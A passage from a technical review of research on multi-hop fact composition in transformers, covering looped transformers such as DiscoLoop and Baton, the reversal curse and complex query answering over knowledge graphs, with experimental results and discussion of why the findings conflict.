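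The smallest sufficient size depended on the graph. Wang, Tan and colleagues measured a graph's complexity by how unpredictable a random walk through it can be, in bits, and found that a model needs about 124 weights per bit, or 0.008 bits per weight. The figure for plain storage is 2 bits per weight, but the ratio between the two means little because the first is based on how hard a graph is to search and the second on how many facts it contains.

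Larger models didn't need less training data for longer chains either. Yao and colleagues repeated their smaller experiment with GPT-2 models of up to about 770 million weights, six times as many as before, and these needed the same number of training questions. In the larger world, a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text needed as many questions as one trained from scratch. Each of these results comes from a single run. In most of Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the gap between a model's loss on trained and on new two-hop questions widened as models grew. They suspect that larger models use some of their extra capacity to memorise answers.

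Public models do improve with size. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the compositionality gap in the open OLMo 2 family fell from 74% in the 1-billion-weight model to 49% in the 32-billion-weight model, with each increase in size bringing a smaller gain. Some of that gain may come from memorised conclusions, which count as successes in this measure. Longer chains remain hard even for the largest models. *ImplicitHop (2026)* reports that three of them, answering from memory without written steps, got 37–64% of two-hop questions right but at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

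## Running the same layers more than once

A standard transformer can use a fact as a second hop only if its upper layers store a copy of that fact, and training on plain statements of the fact doesn't put a copy there. A looped (or recurrent-depth) transformer doesn't need this copy because it runs the same stack of layers several times. Looped models have answered out-of-distribution (OOD) questions that standard models never got right. How often they succeed depends on the training text and on the form in which one run of the layers passes the bridge entity to the next.

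### One store of facts for every hop

A looped transformer answers a question in four steps:

1. It turns each token into a vector, as any transformer does.
2. It runs the vectors through a stack of L layers.
3. It feeds the resulting vectors back into the first layer of the same stack, and repeats this until it has run the stack R times.
4. After the last run, it converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token.

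With h₀ for the token vectors and f for the stack, this is

hᵣ₊₁ = f(hᵣ), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

The model does as much computation as a transformer with L × R layers but stores the weights of only L.

In the question (Superstition, singer, mother), the first run can retrieve Stevie Wonder. The second run uses the same weights that learned (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula) from a plain statement, so it shouldn't matter whether that fact was ever a second hop in training. By the earlier count for the graph of 2,000 entities, a loop needs to store only the 40,000 atomic facts, while the two-zone circuit of a standard model needs to store 78,000 items.

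Wang and colleagues drew this conclusion from their own circuit. They tested it by sharing weights between the two halves of their 8-layer model, so the same four layers run twice, a design they borrowed from the 2019 Universal Transformer. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose, but long after in-distribution accuracy, and they tested only one setting, φ = 12.6.

### A late rise on OOD questions

Kohli and colleagues did a fuller test in April 2026. They trained a stack of four layers on 40,000 atomic facts and 273,600 combined ones, the same numbers Wang and colleagues used at φ = 7.2, and ran the stack 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. They tested each model on 3,000 ID questions and nearly 2,000 OOD questions.

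With one run, the model is an ordinary 4-layer transformer, and it failed on OOD questions. With two runs, OOD accuracy rose and levelled off after about 7,000 epochs (passes through the training set). With four runs, it levelled off after about 2,000. Each epoch takes twice as much computation with four runs as with two, but the total still falls from about 14,000 runs of the stack per training example to about 8,000, and the four-run model also finished sooner in wall-clock time.

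The model with four runs fitted the training set within about 100 epochs, then learned to answer ID questions, and began to answer OOD questions only when its ID accuracy was nearly perfect. Since a loop has every fact available from the start, missing facts can't explain the delay on OOD questions. A more likely cause, identified by Fu and colleagues, is that the second run can't yet read the bridge in the form the first run produces.

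Kohli and colleagues also examined the models with the logit lens and by overwriting vectors. In a standard 8-layer model, the bridge of an OOD question became readable only from layer 7, which they consider too late for a second lookup. Wang and colleagues found the bridge by layer 5 in a model of the same size, so a late bridge can't be the general reason for the failure. In the looped model, the answer depended on the vectors at the first relation's position throughout the first run, and the second run completed the chain.

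*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) repeated the weight-sharing test at φ = 7.2 and scored every combination of ID and OOD facts. The researchers trained one model built like GPT-2 and one built like Llama, on the invented graph and on facts from Wikidata:

| Looped model and data | ID–ID | OOD–ID | ID–OOD | OOD–OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-style, invented graph | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
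| Llama-style, invented graph | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The standard model scored almost zero in the last two columns on the invented graph. For the Wikidata test, the researchers picked the 100 people with the most links in both directions and added all their neighbours, which gave about 16,000 facts about 15,000 entities. They also capped any one answer at 20% of the cases for a given pair of relations. A model that guessed from the relations alone should therefore score no more than about 20%, well below the 62% and 66% in the table. Choosing well-connected people makes the test easier than ordinary text would, because it supplies many combinations for each fact.

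The researchers also measured how closely the bridge vector resembles the vector that the same entity has as an ordinary input. After the first layer of the second run, the cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and −0.003 at the same depth in the standard model. Sharing weights forces this agreement because the same layer has to process both vectors.

Two separate copies of the facts don't work as well as one shared copy. When the researchers trained the lower and upper halves of a standard model separately on all atomic facts, it did well on ID–OOD questions but reached only 25% on OOD–ID and 15% on OOD–OOD questions. The looped model scored about 80% and 60% on the same two types. These figures are lower than those in the table, perhaps because looped models improve with depth. With four layers of computation, the looped model reached only about 10% on OOD–OOD questions, and versions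 with up to 24 layers did better and learned faster.

### Chains longer than any in training

A standard transformer needs more layers for longer chains, but a looped one can run its existing layers more times, even after training. Kohli and colleagues tested this on a smaller graph with 200 entities and 10 relations, where each entity has one fact per relation. Their curriculum started with atomic facts and two-hop questions, and added the next chain length whenever accuracy on new questions reached 95%. Each length contributed 15,000 examples.

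Models trained with more runs learned longer chains. The model with six runs learned chains of up to 13 hops, and those with seven and eight runs reached 16. Eight runs of four layers make 32 layers, so the model used about two layers for each hop. A model trained with a random number of runs per batch, between two and eight, learned chains of about 20 hops.

Every model struggled with still longer chains when it used the same number of runs as in training. With more runs at test time, the six-run model answered questions with up to 17 hops, and the eight-run model reached 24. Models trained with four runs or fewer gained nothing from extra runs. Longer chains in training could have caused part of the difference, so the researchers also trained the models on the same data, with at most 12 hops. The six-run model then reached 14 hops, and the eight-run and random-run models each reached 19.

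The random-run model needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but fewer than about 8,000 for each further hop. The number of examples per chain length also stayed at 15,000, although the graph has 2 million possible four-hop questions and 2 trillion with ten hops. Yao and colleagues found that their standard models needed more questions for every extra hop, even with a curriculum. Kohli and colleagues infer that finding the rule is the hard part, and that a looped model then needs little more training to extend it.

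Running the layers too many times makes the answers worse, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The right answer's margin over its strongest rival rose with each run up to a peak, then fell, and the peak was lower for longer chains. The random-run model lost its margin more slowly than the others, but running it more than 15 times brought no further gain. The researchers let the model stop once its output was reasonably certain and had nearly stopped changing between runs. An earlier rule that checked only for change often stopped too soon.

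In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to answer 80-hop questions, but they were using a shortcut. When the researchers overwrote vectors in a 60-hop question, the answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations. That version used a random graph, in which a relation can lead from several entities to the same one, so the starting point matters less as the chain gets longer. In the final graph, no relation leads from two entities to the same one, so the starting point still affects the answer.

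Every fact in the longer test chains had appeared in combinations during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can follow long chains of facts it has only seen stated individually. The researchers also had to start some weights at zero to make training stable, so that each layer at first passed its input on unchanged. With the usual random start, five runs of one design ranged from no extrapolation to clear extrapolation. Standard transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer chains than the 4-layer one, but never extrapolated beyond the lengths they had trained on.

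### Handing the bridge back as a token

The plain loop of Fu and colleagues answered nearly every question only after they had moved the bridge vector towards the entity's own input vector. DiscoLoop, which they published in July 2026, builds that correction into the model. Between two runs of the stack, it does the following at every position:

1. It reads off the model's current prediction, a probability for every token.
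2. It averages the input vectors of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities. If the model is sure of Stevie Wonder, the average is practically his input vector.
3. It rescales the average and adds it to the vector already there:

new vector = vector after the run + α × rescaled average

The next run thus receives the original vector, including any other information it holds, and a clean copy of the predicted entity. The number α can be fixed, or the model can learn to set it separately for each position. The researchers applied the earlier correction to a finished model, whereas this one is present throughout training, so the weights can adapt to it.

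Fu and colleagues compared DiscoLoop to the plain loop and the standard transformer on the same two graphs as before. They also tried three-hop questions and facts written as English sentences. Most of these scores are approximate:

| Task | Standard (ID / OOD) | Plain loop (ID / OOD) | DiscoLoop (ID / OOD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two hops, one token per entity | Under 20% / 0% | 71% / 8% | Both near 100% |
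| Three hops, one token per entity | Fails on OOD | Fails on OOD | Near 100% / 65% |
| English, "Finley's teacher's wife is" | 40% / 0% | 90% / low | Near 100% / 95% |
| English, "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?" | 20% / 0% | 90% / lower still | Near 100% / 95% |

Fu and colleagues also tracked which questions the models could answer from the first run alone. Early in training, the first run gave the right answers to the two-hop training questions, so the models had memorised them. Around epoch 500, DiscoLoop's first run suddenly lost this ability, and accuracy on new questions jumped at the same time. The plain loop changed in the same way, but later and less completely. A model that no longer stores the combined answers has to work them out in the second run, so this is good evidence that DiscoLoop had learned to join the facts.

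### Baton and its three conditions

In November 2026, Zhang and Chen trained DiscoLoop on their own pair of graphs, and it failed. The graphs were the same size as Fu and colleagues', and again only one of them had combined examples in training. Zhang and Chen wrote the facts as short sentences, such as "Superstition 's singer 's mother is Lula", where each name and each function word is one token.

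The standard 8-layer model, the plain loop and DiscoLoop never exceeded 1.2% on OOD questions, whether they trained only on answers or on every token. Zhang and Chen then gave the plain loop and the standard model four combined sentences per fact instead of two. When trained only on answers, the loop reached 100% on ID questions and the standard model 74%, but neither exceeded 7.2% on OOD questions. A plain loop can therefore master ID questions without learning to answer OOD questions, which its single store of facts should make possible.

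Zhang and Chen's own design, Baton, is a family of looped transformers with an extra slot beside each position. During the first run, the slot holds the input vector of the token at that position. Between the runs, the model replaces this vector with an average of the input vectors of the tokens it predicts there, computed as in DiscoLoop. The second run can then read Stevie Wonder from the slot as if his name had appeared in the text. Baton keeps the average in the slot, whereas DiscoLoop adds it to the vector it was computed from.

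The variants differ in what makes the prediction:

- Baton-H uses the ordinary vector at the position after "Superstition 's singer".
- Baton-Q₀ adds a helper vector there that starts out as the word "is", so that it completes "Superstition's singer is" with the singer's name. No training target acts on the helper directly.
- Baton-Q places the same helper one position earlier.

Comparing these models led Zhang and Chen to propose that a model can answer OOD questions if it meets three conditions:

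1. Both hops use the computation that answers single facts.
2. The bridge enters the second hop as its token's input vector.
3. The position that gives the answer can't read its own answer from the first run, because it could then simply copy that answer.

The next table gives the condition that each model breaks, and its peak and final OOD accuracy, averaged over four to six runs:

| Model | Condition it breaks | Trained only on answers (peak, final) | Trained on every token (peak, final) |
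| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 8 layers | Same computation for both hops | Never above 1.2% | Never above 1.2% |
| Plain loop | Bridge as input vector | Never above 1.2% | Never above 1.2% |
| DiscoLoop | No copying | Never above 1.2% | Never above 1.2% |
| Baton-Q | No copying | 85%, 29% | 69%, 12% |
| Baton-H | Same computation, if trained on every token | 100%, 99% | 0%, 0% |
| Baton-Q₀ | None | 99%, 99% | 78%, 49% |

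Baton-Q failed because of copying. Its helper sits one position earlier, so it writes the answer to a single fact into a slot that the answer position can read. By the end of training, 98% to 100% of the answers about entities in the second graph followed that slot. The model then barely used its ordinary lookup for these entities, but an OOD question needs that lookup for its second hop.

Zhang and Chen tested their proposal by changing one condition at a time. When they trained Baton-H on every token except the second relation, its peak accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, though it then fell to 6%. Hiding the slot that Baton-Q copied from raised its final accuracy from 29% to 80%. In the last test, Baton-Q₀ wrote its raw vector into the slot instead of the token's input vector. As Zhang and Chen had predicted, OOD accuracy never rose above a few per cent, although the helper still predicted the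 right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. This strongly supports the second condition. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because Zhang and Chen derived the conditions from the same failures the conditions explain, and all of it comes from small models and one sentence pattern. The conditions also don't explain why Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ lost part of their accuracy when trained only on answers with another common way of encoding positions.

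### Training on every token

Baton-Q₀ answers almost every OOD question after answer-only training, so it is a good model for comparing that method with the every-token training of language models. Of its six runs trained on every token, four peaked at 89% to 98% accuracy and two at about 50%. All six ended below the answer-only runs, at 14% to 86%.

The model still had both facts when its accuracy fell. At the end of training, the helper predicted the right bridge for 86% to 100% of OOD questions in 17 of the 18 runs that Zhang and Chen checked, and every run still recalled all the single facts of the second graph. Writing the correct bridge into the slot by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The failure is therefore in the second hop, at the position that gives the answer.

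One possible cause of the OOD errors is that the model memorises arbitrary details of its training data. After "Superstition's singer's", the text could continue with any of Stevie Wonder's ten relations, but the training set contains only about two, picked at random. A model that predicts every token can reduce its error by memorising which two. To remove this incentive, Zhang and Chen trained the model to give all ten relations equal probability. Final OOD accuracy rose only from 49% to 58%, so memorising the two relations can't be the whole cause.

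Under this modified training, the model kept 99% to 100% accuracy in all six runs if Zhang and Chen also dropped the prediction of the second relation. Under ordinary training, dropping it raised the final accuracy only to 61%, so predicting the other tokens also does some harm. Zhang and Chen don't know how these predictions change the second hop. Changing the weight decay, the learning rate or another optimiser setting didn't prevent the decline, and doubling the number of combined sentences lowered the final accuracy to 29%.

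This matters for language models because ordinary text often continues a description such as "the singer's" with a relation. Stopping training at the peak would require out-of-distribution test questions to identify it. Zhang and Chen's models have only about 3.4 million weights, and nobody has shown that the same decline happens in a large model trained on varied text.

### Why the results disagree

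Differences in the amount of data or the way the facts were written don't explain the conflicting results for DiscoLoop. Zhang and Chen used as many entities, facts and combined examples as Fu and colleagues, and they repeated the test in the same format of three and four tokens. DiscoLoop still scored 11% on ID questions and zero on OOD questions, while their plain loop scored 78% on ID questions, close to Fu and colleagues' 71%. They trained DiscoLoop 32 times in all, with different learning rates, weight decay and strengths of α, and it failed every time.

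Zhang and Chen traced the failure to copying. The first run had memorised the answers to the two-hop training questions, and DiscoLoop passed each answer to the second run at the position where the model had to give it. When they replaced that signal with a wrong entity, the model answered every test question with the wrong entity. When they trained DiscoLoop without the signal at the answer position but kept it everywhere else, two runs reached 97% and 100% on OOD questions, as Fu and colleagues had reported.

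Both groups therefore agree that passing the bridge as an input vector lets a loop combine facts that it has only seen individually. They disagree about whether DiscoLoop reliably avoids the copying. Fu and colleagues don't give the model size or training settings for this task, so Zhang and Chen couldn't identify what made the difference. The settings clearly matter, because even without the copying, OOD accuracy in two runs with a constant learning rate rose to 98% and 96%, then fell to 43% and 13%.

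The results for plain loops also range from zero to 84%, and here the amount of combined text may well be part of the reason:

| Plain loop | φ | Facts never used in combinations | OOD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | A random 5% of one graph | Rises long after ID accuracy |
| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | A random 5% of one graph | Rises long after ID accuracy |
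| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* | 7.2 | A random 5% of one graph | 84% (GPT-style), 54% (Llama-style) |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | All facts of a second graph, half of the total | 8.3% |
| Zhang and Chen | 2 | All facts of a second graph, half of the total | At most 1.2% |
| Zhang and Chen | 4 | All facts of a second graph, half of the total | At most 7.2% |

φ is not the only thing that changes between the upper and lower rows. In the lower rows, unlike the upper ones, the entities in OOD questions have never been bridges in training, and half of all facts are uncombined. Ye and colleagues found that, in a standard model, OOD facts stopped working even as first hops once they made up half of the facts. A plain loop at φ = 7.2 on the two graphs would separate these causes, since each graph allows a φ of up to 10, but none of these papers includes that run. Until someone makes it, the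 evidence supports plain loops only for new combinations of facts about entities that have already served as bridges.

### Looped language models

Fu and colleagues also trained three looped language models with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens of web text and mathematics. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for the plain loop and 49.8 for PonderLM, which passes only the decoded vector between runs. The gain is small, and the benchmarks test general language skills and knowledge, so the results provide little evidence of how well the models join stored facts.

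Much larger looped models now exist, and Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that a leading commercial model is one of them. Evidence about what large loops do internally is mixed. Kohli and colleagues cite two studies of Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. One found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in its intermediate vectors, and the other found that the vectors follow measurably different paths depending on whether the model answers correctly.

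## Comparisons, reversals and queries with "and", "or" and "not"

Some questions require two stored facts that a model can look up independently, such as the two birth years needed to tell whether Stevie Wonder is older than Elton John. Wang and colleagues trained their standard 8-layer transformer on comparisons like this, and it learned to answer OOD questions without a loop or a second copy of the facts.

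### Two lookups side by side

The comparison world has 1,000 entities, 20 attributes such as age, and 20 ordered values per attribute. An atomic fact gives one entity's value for one attribute, and the values are assigned at random. A question consists of three tokens, the attribute and two entities, and the answer is one of three labels, which for age are "younger", "contemporary" and "older". Of the 20,000 atomic facts, 90% also appeared in training comparisons. The other 10% appeared in training only as single statements, and each OOD question compares two of these.

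At φ = 7.2, accuracy on new ID questions again rose only long after the model had fitted its training set, but this time OOD accuracy rose too. The logit lens and causal tracing revealed how the trained model finds its answer:

1. In layers 1 to 5, the model retrieves each entity's value at that entity's own position.
2. At the attribute's position, it prepares the three possible labels, which are in place by layer 7.
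3. In layers 6 to 8, it compares the two values at the last position and picks the label that fits.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position within a layer, but different weights in each layer. Two lookups at different positions can therefore share one store of facts if they happen in the same layers. The second hop of a chain happens in later layers, so it needs its own copy of the facts. In a comparison, a fact that the model learned as a plain statement is already stored in the layers where the model looks for it. *Grokking in the Wild* reports the same contrast between comparisons and chains on its Wikipedia questions.

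The advantage should shrink when a comparison contains a chain. To say which of two songs has the older singer, a model must first find each singer and then look up their ages, so the age lookup is a second hop.

### A search completed during training

Wang and colleagues then made the comparison task much harder. For each attribute, they removed the OOD entities' values from the training set and added a random 3% of the comparisons between these entities and the other entities. The test questions compare two entities whose values the model has never seen.

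Suppose the training set includes the facts that Anna is younger than Carl, Carl's age value is 8, Dora's is 12, and Ben is older than Dora. These facts imply that Anna is younger than Ben, but proving it requires picking out Carl and Dora. Each entity in a question appears in more than 50 facts on average, and each useful intermediate entity in more than 900. The question doesn't indicate which intermediate entities are useful.

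The researchers trained the small transformer on all 563,000 facts. They also gave the facts to two leading models of 2024 as text in the prompt, about 28,200 per attribute. In a second version, they supplied only the facts within two steps of the entities in the question, about 5,400, which are enough to find the answer.

| Model | Where the facts were | Immediate answer | Written reasoning first |
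| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompt, all facts | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompt, nearby facts | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Prompt, nearby facts | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Small transformer | Weights | 99.3% | Not tested |

Random guessing scores 33.3%. All the percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 150, so the test was probably small, and Gemini's 37.3% is not clearly better than guessing. When Gemini reasoned in writing over all the facts, it concluded in 70.7% of cases that the question had no definite answer, which counted as wrong. Most of the written reasoning that reached the right answer contained invented facts or logical errors.

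The small transformer had worked out most of the missing values during training, although no training example asked for them. When the researchers asked it for such a value directly, it usually gave the right one. To answer a test question, it then only had to compare two values, without any search. This is good evidence that a transformer can derive new facts from stored ones during training and store those too.

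This result is much weaker evidence that storing facts in the weights works better than putting them in the prompt. The small transformer was trained at length on this one task, while the large models read the facts once and had no tools. A short program that narrows down each missing value from the comparisons would also solve the task. The scores are from 2024, and models have since become much better at long written reasoning, so only a rerun on current models could show how much of the gap remains.

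### One fact asked from the other end

A model can fail on a question that needs only one stored fact. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" generally fail to learn "B is A".

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always put the name first and another 30 always put the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. The training set also included facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts can be reversed. When a question followed the order of the training text, the 175-billion-parameter model answered 50.0% correctly for name-first facts and 96.7% for description-first facts. In the opposite order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, and it gave the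 right name no higher probability than a random one. Smaller models, other training settings, more data and a question-and-answer format all gave the same result. However, a model like GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt.

The evidence from real facts is less direct. GPT-4 named the requested parent in 79% of questions about 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent first. The model may also have learned to avoid questions about private people, though Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap.

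*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out the usual explanation, which is that next-token training is one-directional. Reading "A is B" trains the model to predict B after A, but not A after B. In the running example, the model stores Lula under (Stevie Wonder, mother) and has nothing under (Lula, son). Running the layers again should not help, because it adds no new entries.

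He and colleagues found the same weakness at a much larger scale in the T5 and Llama 2 models they had trained on Wikidata. Each training example gave the subject and relation and asked for the object. From seven pairs of opposite relations, they picked 1,050 facts whose reversed versions were not in the training data. As training went on, the models recalled more and more of the original facts but barely improved on the reversed ones.

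They also tested 1,200 missing facts that followed from two stored ones through eight rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". Training did help here, until memorising more facts brought no further gain. These questions name the combined relation directly, so a model doesn't have to follow two relations given in the question. It may also guess from regularities in real data, or remember the answer from its original training. On 350 other facts missing from Wikidata, the larger Llama 2 models did worse than the T5 models, so storing more facts did not reliably improve inference.

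### When a reversal works

Training on both directions of many facts does not teach a standard model to reverse the rest. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) built a dataset of 40,000 statements from 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. They left out the reversed versions of only 200 facts, but a model trained to predict the next token still scored close to 0% on those reversals.

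The researchers also tried two kinds of training that hide words. In BERT-style training, the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other kind keeps the left-to-right model but puts a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, in front of the full sentence, so the model may read B in the copy before it has to predict A.

| Test | Next-token training | BERT type | Hidden copy in front | Hiding words, but never the first entity |
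| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 entities, trained from scratch | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last two rows don't show which method is better, because the BERT model had 340 million parameters, the left-to-right model had 4 billion, and their earlier training differed. The final column matters more, because it shows that reversal worked only if training sometimes required the model to predict the first entity from the rest of the sentence, which amounts to training on the reverse question.

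Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a single stored fact that the models used in both directions, and found little sign of one. Inside the models, the vector for a fact was far from the vector for its reverse. A simple classifier couldn't reliably distinguish pairs made of a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts, though the researchers note that a more complicated link could exist. The models seem to store each direction separately, much as a standard transformer stores a second copy of a fact for the second hop.

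Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on every text both forwards and backwards, leaving chosen strings such as names intact. This doubles the number of training tokens. They argue that more text alone would not solve the reversal curse, because most facts are rare even among trillions of tokens, and a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

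The identity bridge, which Lin and colleagues used for two-hop questions, can help with reversals too. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, using three statements for each:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
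- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model named Bob's wife correctly about half the time, compared with almost never after training on the plain fact alone. This probably happens through the transfer between similar entities that *Feature Resemblance* describes. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, so what the model learns about the wife of one carries over to the other. The simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, and the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

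Ma and colleagues stress that they never train on reversed facts, which is literally true, but their second statement already pairs "wife" with the answer "Alice" and leaves out only Bob's name. The method is also sensitive to weight decay and name length. Accuracy was 55% with weight decay at 0.30, but 12% at 0.15 and 33% at 0.45. It was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long.

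Reversal is much easier when the facts follow a regular pattern. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) placed 2,048 entities on three rings, each in a different random order. The relations were steps of one to four places, clockwise or anticlockwise. A two-layer transformer trained on random walks over these rings correctly answered 94% to 99% of questions about relations that were never stated in training but whose opposites were. It also got 79% to 94% of held-out combinations of two relations right.

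The vectors inside this model also formed a ring. An entity's place on the ring determines its neighbours in both directions, so the model doesn't need a separate entry for each. The geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found works similarly. However, the training walks could still contain the held-out relations as parts of longer combinations, so the model may have been trained on them indirectly. Invented couples have no pattern like the ring, because Bob's place among the husbands doesn't indicate who Alice is.

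### Asking for sets of answers

Many questions have several answers and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Research on complex query answering studies such questions over knowledge graphs. It builds them from four operations on sets of entities:

- Projection follows one relation from every entity in a set. A hop is a projection from a single entity.
- Intersection keeps the entities that belong to all the given sets ("and").
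- Union collects the entities that belong to at least one of them ("or").
- Negation takes every entity outside a set ("not").

For a set A and a relation r, with v and a standing for entities:

projection(A, r) = all v for which (a, r, v) is a fact for some a in A

Bai, Zheng and Song (2023), in *Sequential Query Encoding for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of finding the substances that interact with proteins associated with Alzheimer's or mad cow disease. Suppose the graph links Alzheimer's to proteins P1 and P2, and mad cow disease to P2 and P3:

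1. Projection from Alzheimer's gives {P1, P2}.
2. Projection from mad cow disease gives {P2, P3}.
3. Their union is {P1, P2, P3}.
4. Projection along "interacts with" gives every substance that interacts with at least one of the three.

If the question said "and" instead of "or", step 3 would be an intersection and leave only P2. For proteins linked to Alzheimer's but not to mad cow disease, the model would intersect {P1, P2} with everything outside {P2, P3}, which leaves P1. A model can do steps 1 and 2 in parallel, like the lookups in a comparison, but step 4 needs the result of step 3, like the second hop of a chain.

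Bai and colleagues wrote each query as a sequence of tokens, with brackets to mark its structure, and trained a transformer to turn the sequence into one vector. The model ranks all entities by how well their vectors match the query's vector. It does not use the graph when it answers, so every fact it uses has to come from its weights.

### Query structures absent from training

The researchers trained models on 29 query types with at most two starting entities, then tested them on 29 other types with three. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, averaged over questions and multiplied by 100. A model scores 100 if it always ranks the right answer first and 50 if it always ranks it second. The results below are for three graphs of real facts and cover only answers that follow entirely from facts in the training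 graph. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time.

| Graph | Transformer, trained types | Transformer, new types | Transformer with relative positions, new types | LSTM, new types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FB15k | 49.1 | 13.4 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| FB15k-237 | 59.2 | 15.1 | 28.8 | 33.4 |
| NELL | 85.5 | 22.2 | 48.9 | 60.1 |

The LSTM scored about as well as the transformer on the trained types but lost much less on the new ones, so difficulty alone can't explain the transformer's larger drop. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the way a standard transformer numbers its tokens from the start of the text, which puts familiar parts of a longer query at unfamiliar positions. Encoding the distance between tokens instead roughly doubled the transformer's scores on new types, though the LSTM still scored higher.

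Tsang, Wang and Song (2025), in *Transformers for Complex Query Answering over Knowledge Hypergraphs*, answer a query one operation at a time, using one transformer for projections and another for intersections and unions. They withheld four of 14 query types from one model's training and trained a second model on all 14. On a graph called JF17k, the first model scored 38.8 on chains of three projections after training only on shorter chains, close to the second model's 42.8. On intersections of three sets, which were also new to the first model, it scored 42.7 and the second model scored 75.2.

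The chains probably carry over because every projection uses the same weights, as in a looped transformer. Tsang and colleagues attribute the failure on intersections to the way the model handles three sets. It combines two of them and then combines the result with the third, but in training its intersection network had never received its own output as an input. When they replaced that network with a fixed formula from fuzzy logic, which handles degrees of truth between true and false, the model scored 71.0 on three-set intersections without training on them.

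*Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (2020) goes further and trains only on single facts. An outside procedure splits each query into steps, uses the weights to supply the facts, and passes the results between steps. On FB15k, training uses about 960,000 examples, compared with 65 million for methods that also train on combined queries.

### Benchmarks that mostly need one missing link

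Standard benchmarks in this field also include queries whose answers depend on facts missing from the training graph. The model has to guess these facts from patterns in the rest of the graph, which is a different ability from combining stored facts. According to *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (2023), a query counts as hard if answering it requires at least one missing link. A two-step query can therefore be hard even if the model has memorised one of the steps.

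*Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking where Aaron Judge's baseball team is located. If the training graph includes where the Yankees are based but not that Judge plays for them, the model has to predict only one link. The paper cites an analysis by Gregucci and colleagues, who found that such queries dominate the benchmarks and that the best methods do far worse when every link is missing. According to *CQD-SHAP* (2025), that analysis found that 98.1% of two-step query-answer pairs need only one predicted link and 1.9% need two.

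Brunink and colleagues used the harder queries that Gregucci and colleagues had built to compare five leading methods with a procedure that involves no training. For the Judge question, the procedure ignores Judge, counts the paths that lead from any baseball player through a team to each location, and ranks the locations from most paths to fewest. On the harder version of FB15k-237, it scored 4.0 on two-step chains and 3.9 on three-step chains, while the best trained methods scored 5.2 and 4.0. The trained methods had a clearer lead on intersections of two sets, where the best scored 11.3 and counting scored 5.2.

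This criticism casts doubt on claims that a model reasons over several missing facts at once, but it does not affect the scores in the table for Bai and colleagues' models, because those answers need no missing links. The counting procedure and the trained methods ranked largely different answers near the top, and combining them consistently improved the results, so the trained models are not simply counting paths.

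## Facts added to a trained model by fine-tuning

Most of the models discussed so far started from random weights and learned only facts about an invented world. Developers more often take a language model already trained on much of the web and add facts by fine-tuning it. Its earlier training included many combinations of facts, so it may already have a general way of combining them. Whether it can combine facts that it learns later depends on what else it has learned about the entities involved.

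### Two invented facts in separate documents

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, by Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans, is the most controlled test. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on chains of invented facts, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a place called Showing. Because the facts are invented, a model can answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?" only by combining them.

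Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, and the two facts of a chain never appeared in the same document. For some chains, the training set also included the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written steps, to show the models what such questions require. The researchers then tested the models on chains that had no such examples in the training set.

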